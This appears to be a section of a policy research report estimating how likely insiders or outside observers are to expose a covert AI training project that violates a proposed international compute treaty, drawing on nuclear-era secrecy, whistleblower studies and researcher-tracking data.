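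In 1944 all the uranium enriched at Oak Ridge was for the bomb, so every operator there was contributing to the secret project, whether they knew it or not. A technician at a chip factory, however, makes a product with thousands of lawful buyers and can't know which chips will end up in a prohibited training run, because nobody may have decided yet. Someone further down the supply chain could notice that a shipment went to an address that isn't on any register. That would be worth reporting, but it wouldn't show what the chips computed.

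Whether AI talent is still concentrated depends on which of these groups one means. The leading researchers clearly are concentrated, since they number in the hundreds and a few companies employ most of them. *AI Sovereignty* reports pay packages from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) similarly finds that few organisations outside the frontier laboratories and some academic groups can do difficult evaluation and safety work quickly.

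Technical staff as a whole are still concentrated in a few companies, but their number is no longer small, at least if Anthropic's growth is typical. Chip-making employs a great many people in very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. The 70,000 conference-goers and the millions with basic skills are not concentrated enough to make verification easier. A treaty body could plausibly know the first few hundred people by name, but a covert project could also recruit others.

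### What each person sees

Because of compartmentalization, only some of the people counted in these totals would know about the project. Some compartmentalization happens even when no one intends to hide anything, since large technical projects have to divide up the work.

An engineer at an AI company might spend months on the software that feeds text to the chips, or on recovering from hardware failures. They know they are helping to train a model and may be able to look up its size. A data supplier receives an order, perhaps for several thousand physics problems with worked solutions, and has no reason to know which model will be trained on them. A data centre technician sees racks, temperatures, power use and broken parts. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows how many it has rented out and for how long.

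Managers know a project's budget and purpose. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to approve a costly training run. It says this authority rests with chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. These people are the most certain to know about a deliberate violation, and they will usually have ordered it.

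A permitted and a prohibited run can look alike to nearly everyone else. Take the limits that Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft treaty prohibits any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and lets runs between 10^22 and 10^24 go ahead with approval and monitoring. The size of a run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. An H100 chip working at half its rated speed performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. A thousand of them would therefore reach the limit after

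10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. A ten-day run on those chips would be lawful if the inspectors had approved it. If the developer simply left the same program running for a fortnight, it would break the treaty. The racks would draw the same power on the last day as on the first, and nobody would have changed a line of code.

A developer's accounts would not reveal the violation either. At $2 an hour for each chip, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in their calculations, reaching the limit costs about $560,000. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' report on the filing. A run a hundred times as large would still cost less than one per cent of that. To recognise the violation, a person would have to know the number of chips, the dates and the legal limit, and that all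 the chip-hours went to one run rather than twenty small ones.

Baker and colleagues think that power readings may show whether chips are training a model or serving one to users, but are too coarse to show which kind of training it is. A technician watching a power meter in the control room is unlikely to be able to tell either.

Rules against particular kinds of research create a different problem, because workers can know what they are doing without knowing that it is forbidden. The draft treaty restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI but allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train a medical model may have found a cheaper way to train general-purpose models too. The treaty body would set the boundary and could move it, so an employee might believe that last year's ruling still applied. Scher suggests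 teaching researchers the rules, which would cost little and would help some insiders recognize prohibited work.

One hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because the software requires approvals, several layers of staff sign off, and others test the finished chips for anomalies. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips' monitoring features would have to hide the change from all of these people or bring them into the secret.

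### Need-to-know at AI companies

AI companies also restrict information internally, mainly to keep it from competitors and foreign spies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company told employees about a given "compute multiplier", a discovery that makes training more efficient, only if they needed to know. A fair number of employees could then leak one of these secrets, but very few could leak them all. Amodei compared the method to that of intelligence agencies.

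The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had a similar system, called "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, project members had to check that a colleague was inside the Strawberry "tent" before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. Information still leaked, and Reuters published the project's code name and general aim in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of the model.

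This kind of secrecy hinders the work. According to one of the *Financial Times*' sources, OpenAI at first gave people access to either everything or nothing, and only later began giving staff access to the particular things they needed. AI research also suffers for a technical reason when people can't see each other's results. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and a study which found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. A researcher who tests ideas on a few chips therefore needs to know the results of large runs. If the company withholds them, the researcher may spend months refining an idea that a colleague already knows is useless.

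At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held regular colloquia where the scientific staff could discuss the whole weapon. General Groves was inclined to oppose this, but the physicists could not solve the weapon's problems in isolation. As a result, many people there understood the bomb. A covert AI project would face a similar tradeoff, because limiting what its staff knew would slow their work.

These examples are weak evidence about how well a company could hide something illegal. OpenAI employees who were not let in on the Strawberry project knew they worked for an AI company that was building its next model. OpenAI was protecting a technical method, and its staff had no reason to think the project was wrong.

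A treaty could even make compartmentalization worse. Scher lists secured workrooms without personal devices as a way to stop researchers at declared developers from doing prohibited work on the side. These rooms would also make it harder for an honest employee to take evidence out.

### From total staff to informed insiders

The table below covers two invented cases. In the first, a declared developer secretly exceeds the training limit while running a lawful business. In the second, a government runs a covert project using a hidden data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

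A site of that size is a realistic possibility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. It suggests that further work could account for most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced, which is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. According to the paper, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but it does not rule out a hidden site of that size, let alone one of 10,000.

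A covert team of 200 researchers and engineers is in line with the Chinese contributor lists. It also fits Scher's informal guess that a ban would cut the world's effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, which would be equivalent to 50–500 people for a workforce of 5,000.

| Step | Declared developer | Covert project | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with some access | 7,300 | 1,020 | Declared: Anthropic's 5,300 employees, plus 2,000 outside workers (assumption). Covert: 200 on the model, 20 in charge, 800 who build, supply and run the site (assumptions) |
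| People who work on the model | 500 | 200 | Declared: near GPT-5's 470 contributors. Covert: near DeepSeek-V3's 199 |
| Of these, people who see enough to judge it | 150 | 200 | Declared: 30 per cent, the core share of GPT-4's list. Covert: everyone, because the research itself is banned (assumption) |
| Of these, people who recognise a violation | 50 | 100 | Declared: one in three (assumption). Covert: one in two, while the rest believe a cover story (assumption) |
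| Managers, lawyers and security staff who know | 20 | 20 | Assumption |
| Outside or site workers who recognise a violation | 0 of 2,000 | 80 of 800 | Declared: none (assumption). Covert: one in ten (assumption) |
| **Informed insiders** | **70** | **200** | Sum of the three rows above |

On these numbers, the covert project has about a seventh as many insiders as the declared developer but nearly three times as many who know enough to expose it. That is about one insider in five, compared with one in a hundred at the declared developer. The share is higher because a covert project breaks the rules by existing. The draft treaty allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so an electrician who knows that a building is full of AI chips and that inspectors don't know about it has seen a violation, even without knowing anything about training runs. Wasil and colleagues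 include local residents among the people who might report an undeclared site, but the table leaves them out.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. If the cover story convinces nine out of ten researchers at the covert project, perhaps because officials tell them that the treaty has a military exemption, and none of the site workers suspects anything, only 40 people would know. If nobody believes the story, 300 would. At the declared developer, 520 people would know about a violation so blatant that everyone on the model team recognised it, but only 25 would know if just five engineers had the figures needed to work it out. Both cases also assume that people still do most of the work, although Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic already had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

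Even the generous estimates come to a few hundred people, far below the tens of thousands in Scher's overall estimate. Some of the central estimates are above and some below the number of people in Dimona's plutonium plant, which had about 150 and stayed secret for about two decades.

A treaty could have some influence over this number. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared to the inspectors. An engineer who knows the true size of a run could then compare it with the declared one, without having to remember the limit or guess what the lawyers had arranged. If all 150 people who see enough to judge the run did this, the declared developer would have 170 informed insiders instead of 70. A public register of AI data centres would let the electrician make a similar check.

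## Does a smaller workforce make disclosure more or less likely?

A smaller workforce makes disclosure less likely unless each AI insider is more likely to talk than a nuclear insider was. Each would need to be from about six to more than a hundred times as likely to talk, depending mainly on who counts as an insider.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that N people could reveal a secret and that each has the same small disclosure rate, r, per year. If the people act independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals the secret within t years is

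1 − exp(−rNt).

The chance that nobody talks is exp(−rNt), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rNt. The expected number of disclosures is rNt. When rNt is well below one, it is also roughly the chance of a disclosure, so halving the workforce roughly halves that chance.

The risk of disclosure depends as much on how long a secret must be kept as on how many people know it. A thousand people who keep a secret for ten years run the same risk as ten thousand who keep it for one. This helps violators in AI, because a developer can finish a training run in weeks, while nuclear programmes took years. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A report within a year would be early enough to interrupt most weapons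 programmes, but often too late to stop a training run.

### An estimate from exposed secrets

The best-known estimate of r comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would need too many people to stay secret. The estimate rests on three real secrets that insiders exposed:

- Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013.
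- Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, in 1972.
- Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory in the 1990s.

For each secret, Grimes estimated the rate of exposure from the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50 per cent by then. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gives a rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year. Tuskegee gives 4.20 in a million and the FBI case 245 in a million, 60 times the PRISM figure. Grimes used the lowest rate to give conspiracies the best chance of staying secret.

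If each person has about a 4 in a million chance of disclosing the secret in a given year, a workforce of 125,000, roughly the Manhattan Project's peak, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one disclosure that year. The chance falls to about 8 per cent for 20,000 people and about 0.4 per cent for 1,000. Grimes's own equation gives 33 per cent for the largest group because it treats the yearly chance of a leak as the number of leaks expected per year, which therefore can't exceed one. The two methods give nearly the same results for small groups.

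The paper contained a mathematical error, but it doesn't affect these figures. Three days after publication, a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that the equations failed for groups that change in size. In the original graphs, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible because a revealed secret can't become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this and left the results for groups of constant size unchanged. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the same rate without adding any new cases.

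### Why the rate is so uncertain

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the algebra. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are secrets that came out. As with the nuclear record, leaving out the secrets that people kept makes the estimated disclosure rate too high.

The headcounts, by contrast, make the estimated rate too low. The 30,000 people in the PRISM calculation are the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes acknowledges that far fewer probably knew of the programme. If only 300 did, the rate among those who knew would be a hundred times higher. Hagen also disputes the dates. Grimes dated the Tuskegee conspiracy from 1947, when penicillin had become the effective treatment, but doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932.

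The table below applies Grimes's method to different counts of the same people, and to two of the secret weapons programmes described earlier.

| Secret | People counted | Years | Disclosures per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000, all NSA staff | 6 | 4 |
| Tuskegee, from 1947 | 6,700, all health service officers | 25 | 4 |
| Tuskegee, from 1932 | 6,700, all health service officers | 40 | 3 |
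| FBI forensics | 500, all forensic staff | 6 | 245 |
| FBI forensics | 28, hair examiners only | 6 | 4,400 |
| Soviet biological weapons | 60,000, whole workforce | 14 | 0.8 |
| Dimona | 2,700, whole workforce | 20 | 13 |
| Dimona | 150, plutonium plant only | 20 | 235 |

The highest rate is more than 5,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from counting everyone on the payroll in some cases and only those close to the secret in others. The 28 hair examiners are probably too narrow a group, since Whitehurst exposed problems across the whole laboratory. Each rate is also based on a single successful disclosure, so even those with a sensible headcount are rough.

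Hagen also reports an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators. They worked at the institutions and found out what others there were doing. The objection matters less for societal verification, which relies on anyone whose work gives them access, but it does suggest that the people running a prohibited project may be less likely to expose it than colleagues who come across it.

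### How much more talkative AI insiders would have to be

A covert AI project with 1,000 workers would need a disclosure rate 125 times as high as the Manhattan Project's to run the same risk of exposure. If the Manhattan Project's rate was 4 in a million per year, the AI project's would have to be about 500 in a million, or one disclosure a year for every 2,000 people. The FBI rate for all forensic staff is only about half that.

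But this comparison assumes that a carpenter at Oak Ridge was as likely to reveal the bomb as a physicist at Los Alamos. Beri and Baker found that at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often people with partial knowledge tried and failed. Still, this finding is a good reason to compare only the informed insiders in each workforce.

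If about one per cent of the Manhattan Project's workers understood it, roughly 1,250 people did. A covert AI project was estimated earlier to have 200 informed insiders, so each would need to be about six times as likely to talk for disclosure to be as likely as in the Manhattan Project. A declared developer that secretly exceeds a training limit was estimated to have 70, so each would need to be about 18 times as likely to talk. For a covert project, the right figure lies somewhere between six and 125, because uninformed workers can still reveal useful traces, as the gossip about Los Alamos did.

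The Manhattan Project was also exceptionally large. Dimona's plutonium plant had fewer people than the 200 informed insiders in the imagined AI project, so the AI project would not need a higher disclosure rate per person to match Dimona's chance of exposure. But at Dimona's rate per person, those 200 insiders would have only about a 5 per cent chance of exposing their project in a year and a 21 per cent chance over five years.

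A treaty would need much more than that. For a 90 per cent chance of disclosure within two years, each of the 200 would need about a 0.6 per cent chance of disclosing each year, or 5,800 in a million. That is nearly 25 times the Dimona rate and higher than any rate in the table.

### From knowing to being believed

The features of the AI workforce might supply the missing factor by making each insider more likely to make a useful disclosure. To do so, the person must know what is going on, recognise that it breaks the agreement, object to it, find a safe way to report it and persuade the authority that it is true. The chances of getting through each step multiply, so modest gains at several steps can produce a large gain overall. Doubling three of them makes a useful report eight times as likely. But no chance can exceed 100 per cent, so if half of nuclear insiders already got through a step,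 the chance for AI insiders can be at most double that.

For a covert project, the steps of knowing and recognising supply most of the factor of 125. About one in five of its workers would be an informed insider, compared with one in a hundred on the Manhattan Project, which is a gain of 20. The gain arises because an AI project doesn't need tens of thousands of people to build and run enrichment plants without knowing why. It doesn't depend on AI researchers' mobility or foreign ties. At a declared developer, the share is about one in a hundred, so there is no gain.

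Scher and colleagues argue that people involved in a secret violation may want to stop it because they fear superintelligent AI themselves. Moral motives seem to matter, since Beri and Baker found them in at least 26 of their 30 cases. But many bomb designers also had misgivings, and nearly all of them stayed and kept quiet.

A ban would also change who does the work. Scher expects the threat of prison and the social stigma to drive most people out of prohibited research. Those who joined a covert project anyway would tend to be the people who objected least. The project's recruiters would risk being reported by anyone who turned them down. Scher suggests increasing this risk by having investigators pose as recruiters, so that researchers could never be sure who was making an offer.

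At least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied feared retaliation. To let employees report safely, Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send them to a nearby building that the verifiers control. If every visit lasts the same length of time, the employer can't tell who used it to report something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and possible to set up within a year.

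Scher would add asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. But a secret state laboratory may never pay a penalty, so the treaty's members would have to fund the reward.

These measures are reasons to build a reporting system, but nearly all of them would work just as well at a uranium plant, so they don't make AI workers better informants than nuclear workers. AI workers may even be less likely to report. Beri and Baker describe their industry as fairly tight-knit and think people could suffer socially for reporting. Social pressure was already a deterrent in at least 47 per cent of their cases. An AI researcher who reports a project may lose friends as well as a job, and future employers will probably hear about it.

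At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers doubted, with some reason, that anyone would act on their report. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been true, since only tips that lead to penalties earn rewards, but someone still had to sort through them all.

Hagen shows that true reports often have little effect. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also warned about the agency's surveillance. Their warnings changed little until Snowden produced documents. Public Health Service employee Bill Jenkins and a group of other Black professionals sent an editorial about Tuskegee to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but it had no effect. This is another reason to distrust Grimes's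 rate, which assumes that any leak is enough to expose a secret.

Participants in *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an online forum discussion, thought that an AI whistleblower would likewise need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a large set of internal messages. The visibility of AI researchers would help a little, since verifiers could quickly confirm that a well-known researcher had the expertise to understand what they were describing. The address of an undeclared data centre would help much more, because inspectors could go and look.

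For a covert project, the knowing and recognising steps account for a factor of about 20, so the other three steps would have to make up the remaining factor of about six. If AI insiders were twice as likely to object and three times as likely to be believed, that would be enough. Nobody has measured either, and careful recruitment could easily cancel out the greater likelihood of objecting. At a declared developer, the other three steps would have to make up the entire factor of 18, which is much less plausible.

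### Insiders who think alike

The formula also assumes that each insider decides independently. Grimes recognises that the rate will vary between conspiracies and suggests that future models include how conspirators influence one another. For a small project, these effects could matter more than the exact number of people.

Shared loyalty within projects can make exposure less likely even if the average disclosure rate stays the same. Suppose that rate is high enough to give a 90 per cent chance of exposure. If half of all covert projects have staff so loyal that nobody ever talks, while people in the other half talk at twice the average rate, the chance of exposing any given project falls to just under 50 per cent. More time or more staff would barely help, because the loyal half would still stay silent.

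Screening lowers the average chance that a worker will disclose the project. If one researcher in ten accounts for 90 per cent of the risk, a project that keeps those people out cuts its disclosure rate to about a ninth. It is easier to vet 200 people than 125,000, and the Manhattan Project's vetting let in Fuchs and Hall. But a covert AI project might struggle to be selective if only a few thousand people in the world could do the work.

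One disclosure can also prompt others, which could decide whether anyone believes the first report, though it doesn't change the chance of that report being made. Suppose a treaty body acts only when two insiders independently report the same violation. At 4 disclosures per million people per year, a workforce of 125,000 has about a 9 per cent chance of producing two reports in a year. For a workforce of 1,000, the chance is less than one in 100,000. A small workforce is therefore much less likely to meet a rule that requires corroboration, unless the first report encourages colleagues to come forward.

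There is weak evidence that one disclosure may encourage others. In at least 67 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, someone had already blown the whistle on the organisation. But most of these organisations had more than 10,000 employees, and large organisations would have more whistleblowers even if none inspired another. A treaty body investigating a small project would do better to accept a single report backed by documents or a location than to wait for a second insider.

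### What silence proves

Most of the time, a treaty body will have no credible report of cheating. How much this should reassure its members depends on how likely a report would be if a state were cheating.

Imagine 100 states, of which 20 are cheating, and suppose that insiders expose 30 per cent of the cheats. Six are caught and 14 are not. There are now 94 states about which nobody has reported anything, and 14 of them are cheating, or about 15 per cent. Silence has lowered the estimate only from 20 per cent to 15. If insiders exposed 90 per cent of cheats, just two would remain among 82 silent states, and the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of cheating before the wait and d is the chance that insiders would have exposed it, the chance of cheating after silence is

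p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The covert project with 200 informed insiders falls at the weak end of this range. At the Dimona plant's rate of disclosure, the insiders would have about a 9 per cent chance of exposing it within two years. Two years without a disclosure would therefore lower the estimated probability that such a project exists from 20 per cent to only 18.5 per cent.

Waiting longer gives only limited reassurance. If half of all covert projects have completely loyal staff, 10 of the 20 cheating states will never be exposed. Even after decades, 10 of the 90 states with no disclosure would still be cheating, so the estimated probability that any one of them is cheating could not fall below 11 per cent.

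The starting estimate also matters, and rival governments are unlikely to agree on it. If insiders would have exposed 30 per cent of cheats, a government that initially put the chance of cheating at 50 per cent would still put it at 41 per cent after no one came forward. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. A reader's comment on the piece quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

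A lack of reports is also evidence of compliance only if researchers are able to speak. If a government keeps its researchers away from the verifiers, they will report nothing whether or not it is cheating. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so that a government could not benefit from silencing its researchers.

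## Could outsiders notice AI researchers joining a secret project?

A government can stop its researchers from talking, but it is harder to hide that they have left their jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, an expert on nuclear fission (the splitting of atoms that powers an atomic bomb), inferred from foreign journals that other countries were working on such a bomb. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published new work on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a bomb.

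Flerov was right about the Anglo-Americans but only partly right about Germany, whose uranium project never came close to a weapon. The silence also began before the United States had a bomb programme. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that a group of physicists first tried to restrict publication in the spring of 1939 because they foresaw how powerful such a weapon would be. Some papers stayed out of print for years, including those on the discovery of plutonium, which *Physical Review* published in April 1946 (APS News, 2024). Flerov's inference was therefore a good lead that still needed checking. The website Scientific Russia reports that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

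The same method would fail under a treaty that banned certain AI research, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing it too. Outsiders would have to look for missing researchers instead of a drop in publications. The IAEA already analyses scientific literature as part of its inspections, and Scher thinks a treaty body could do the same for AI, though mainly to catch people who publish banned work openly.

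### What outsiders can see now

AI researchers leave many more traces than physicists did in the 1940s. Their papers list employers and co-authors, public code repositories record who changed what and when, and many researchers post their career histories on networking sites. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) used OpenReview, a peer-review website, to identify the institutions behind every paper accepted at that year's NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. The China AI Atlas, a public website, uses OpenReview profiles to track the careers of researchers in China.

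*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is the best test of how visible researchers' moves are to outsiders. Sheehan and Zhuang started with 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American institutions. Six years later they could account for all 100, although none seems to have been hiding. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

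Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart had less success with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution covered the 356 people named on the company's seven main papers, but they could establish past or present affiliations for only 271. The other 24 per cent were missing even though they had put their names to the work of a world-famous company. Many of them are probably young researchers with short records.

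Some data sources also leave out the places where a treaty would most need them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the data firm Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. ThePrint (2026) points out that the AI Index uses figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks researchers only outside China, which probably explains the conflict.

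Co-author networks could help investigators decide which absences matter. Thirty-one people appear on all seven DeepSeek papers. If ten of them were missing from the company's next paper and published nowhere else, that would be more suspicious than the disappearance of ten researchers who had never published together.

### Where researchers train, work and move

In March 2026 The Economist published an analysis of almost 4,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. It used the same method as the 2019 study that Sheehan and Zhuang took their sample from, so the two years are comparable.

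| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | About half |
| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 12% |
| Work in China | 11% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 32% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, stayed there | About a third | 68% |
| Of Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, returned to China | 12% | 28% |

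The figures probably overstate China's share of the best researchers, since Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion and many leading American researchers work for companies that publish little. Still, about two-thirds of these authors work in the United States or China, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of them.

AI researchers do change employers, but good figures on how often are scarce. Of the 87 who stayed at American institutions, 41 now work for companies and 40 are professors, and Sheehan and Zhuang say many moved from universities to business during the six years. More than four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had been there for less than two years, and that growth suggests even faster movement. Frequent moves give researchers acquaintances across the industry, but they also make a new job too ordinary to attract attention.

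AI researchers still have international ties, but these are weakening. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. A researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects the elite to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers do so less. Exit controls would weaken these ties further.

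A government could also choose people without ties abroad. Of the DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had never had an affiliation outside China. These authors from a single company could fill nearly three-quarters of the 200 positions assumed earlier for a covert project. Another 80 had worked or studied in the United States, and most of them are now in China. They probably have former colleagues abroad who would notice if they went quiet, so the project's organisers would have a reason to leave them out.

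Recruiting researchers for a secret project without outsiders noticing would be harder in the United States. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent earned their first degree in China, the same share as in the United States. A secret American project that admitted only people with security clearances would have to exclude many of those educated in China. If it recruited from an existing laboratory, the remaining staff could see who had left.

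### When silence is normal

Flerov's method would now raise a false alarm about nearly every leading American AI company. AlgeriaTech News, summarising the AI Index, reports that developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without their training code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose how much training data they used or how long training took. A professor who joins one of these companies may stop publishing for purely commercial reasons, and to outsiders this looks much like joining a secret state laboratory.

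A company can withhold its methods and still name its staff. OpenAI listed its contributors to GPT-5, and The Economist could trace the education of 483 of them, but the list mixed researchers with marketing and design staff. DeepSeek still publishes its methods and its authors' names, most recently for its V4 model in April 2026. If it suddenly stopped, that would be stronger evidence of a change than continued silence from Anthropic. A government that wanted to avoid attention would therefore do better to recruit from a company that already publishes little.

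### Monitoring employment under a treaty

A treaty could give inspectors more information than public profiles do. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a treaty body interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields, monitor their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly proposes checking that experts are not contributing to covert national projects. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the necessary skills, including specialists in designing and making chips.

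Few other proposals include employment monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight in *How to Catch a GPU* and found it in only two, both with Aaron Scher as lead author. Five of the eight would protect whistleblowers. Scher's later list of 28 measures has no separate entry for employment monitoring, but it suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring.

Tax and payroll records would show where researchers worked even if they never updated a public profile. But the state being checked would supply those records and could falsify them to hide a covert project. So employment monitoring would work better against a company acting without its government's knowledge than against the government itself.

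Paying researchers to stay in peaceful work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet weapons scientists, might help more. A ban on frontier research could put thousands of people out of work, and outsiders would lose track of many of them while they looked for other work. Those who accepted grants would have to report regularly on what they were doing, which would leave fewer people to trace.

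Such monitoring could also harm innocent people. Scher warns that governments could use verification measures for political repression. The United States has already brought high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. A monitoring system that treated foreign ties as suspicious would discourage the contacts that help outsiders notice a researcher's absence.

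### How much a disappearance would show

Suppose a treaty body tracks 20,000 researchers and loses sight of 1,000 of them each year for innocent reasons. Some leave the field, some fall ill and some join start-ups that have not yet announced themselves. A covert project then recruits 200 of the 20,000, and 160 of these drop from view while the other 40 keep up appearances. The share of missing researchers who work on the project is

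160 ÷ (1,000 + 160) = 14 per cent.

If the project takes only 30 people and 24 of them vanish, those 24 make up about 2 per cent of the 1,024 people investigators would be looking at. There would be roughly 42 innocent people for every one in the project.

Both figures assume that the project exists. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it does, as in the earlier example of cheating states, the chance that a randomly chosen missing researcher works on the larger project falls from 14 per cent to about 3 per cent.

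An unusually high number of missing researchers might be a sign of a secret project, but it could also have innocent causes. If innocent disappearances varied only by chance, the yearly total would usually be between about 940 and 1,060, so 1,160 would stand out, unlike 1,024. However, a wave of layoffs or new start-ups could easily add 160 disappearances, and a treaty that closed whole research programmes would probably cause much larger swings in its first few years.

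For well-known researchers, assuming that 5 per cent drop out of sight each year is probably too pessimistic. At that rate Sheehan and Zhuang would have lost track of about 26 of their 100 researchers over six years, but they lost none. Even allowing for luck in such a small sample, the true rate for such researchers is probably below half a per cent a year. If it were half a per cent for everyone tracked, only 100 people would disappear from view for innocent reasons, and the project's share of the missing would rise to 62 per cent for the large team and 19 per cent for the small one. The gaps in the DeepSeek data suggest that less prominent researchers would be much harder to follow.

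Investigators could get the same improvement by contacting everyone who disappears. If they cleared nine in ten of the innocent people with a call or a visit, and none of the covert staff could give a convincing account, the shares would again be 62 and 19 per cent. They would have to contact about 1,160 people a year, or fewer than five per working day, which a small office could manage. But the researchers' home government would have to let the investigators reach them.

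### Looking for clusters

Disappearances are more informative if they are concentrated in one speciality. Suppose 1,000 of the tracked researchers are experts in training large models, and 50 of them normally vanish each year. If 40 of the large project's missing recruits come from this group, 90 vanish that year, and 44 per cent of them work on the project.

Recruiting heavily from one employer could expose even the small project. In a laboratory with 200 tracked researchers, ten would normally disappear from view each year. If all 24 of the small project's missing recruits came from there, 34 would disappear, and 71 per cent of them would be in the project. The treaty body would have to set a fairly high threshold for raising an alarm, because among 100 laboratories of this size about two would lose 17 or more people by chance. A group might also leave together to found a company. But 34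 disappearances would justify asking the laboratory's managers where everyone went.

A careful recruiter would take one or two people from each of many laboratories, which would make the pattern of departures harder to see. But the team members would be strangers to one another, and the recruiter would have to approach people in more laboratories, any of whom might report the offer.

### How recruits could stay out of sight

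A secret project could most easily avoid leaving a gap in the public record by hiring people who barely appear in it. The Economist reports that 47 per cent of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. Few of these students would be on a list of established experts. A project could also train people from other fields, as Anthropic has done.

Established researchers could join without disappearing. A professor might spend two days a week on the project and still teach, attend conferences and publish. Someone else might take a cover job at a real software company, where a payroll check would confirm their employment. Colleagues could also add absent researchers' names to new papers.

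The table shows how quickly these methods weaken the signal, keeping the original assumption of 1,000 innocent disappearances.

| Covert project | Recruits who vanish | Share of all missing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 staff, all tracked beforehand | 160 | 14% |
| 200 staff, half of them untracked juniors | 80 | 7% |
| The same, with half of the 80 given cover jobs or part-time work | 40 | 4% |
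| 30 staff, all tracked beforehand | 24 | 2% |

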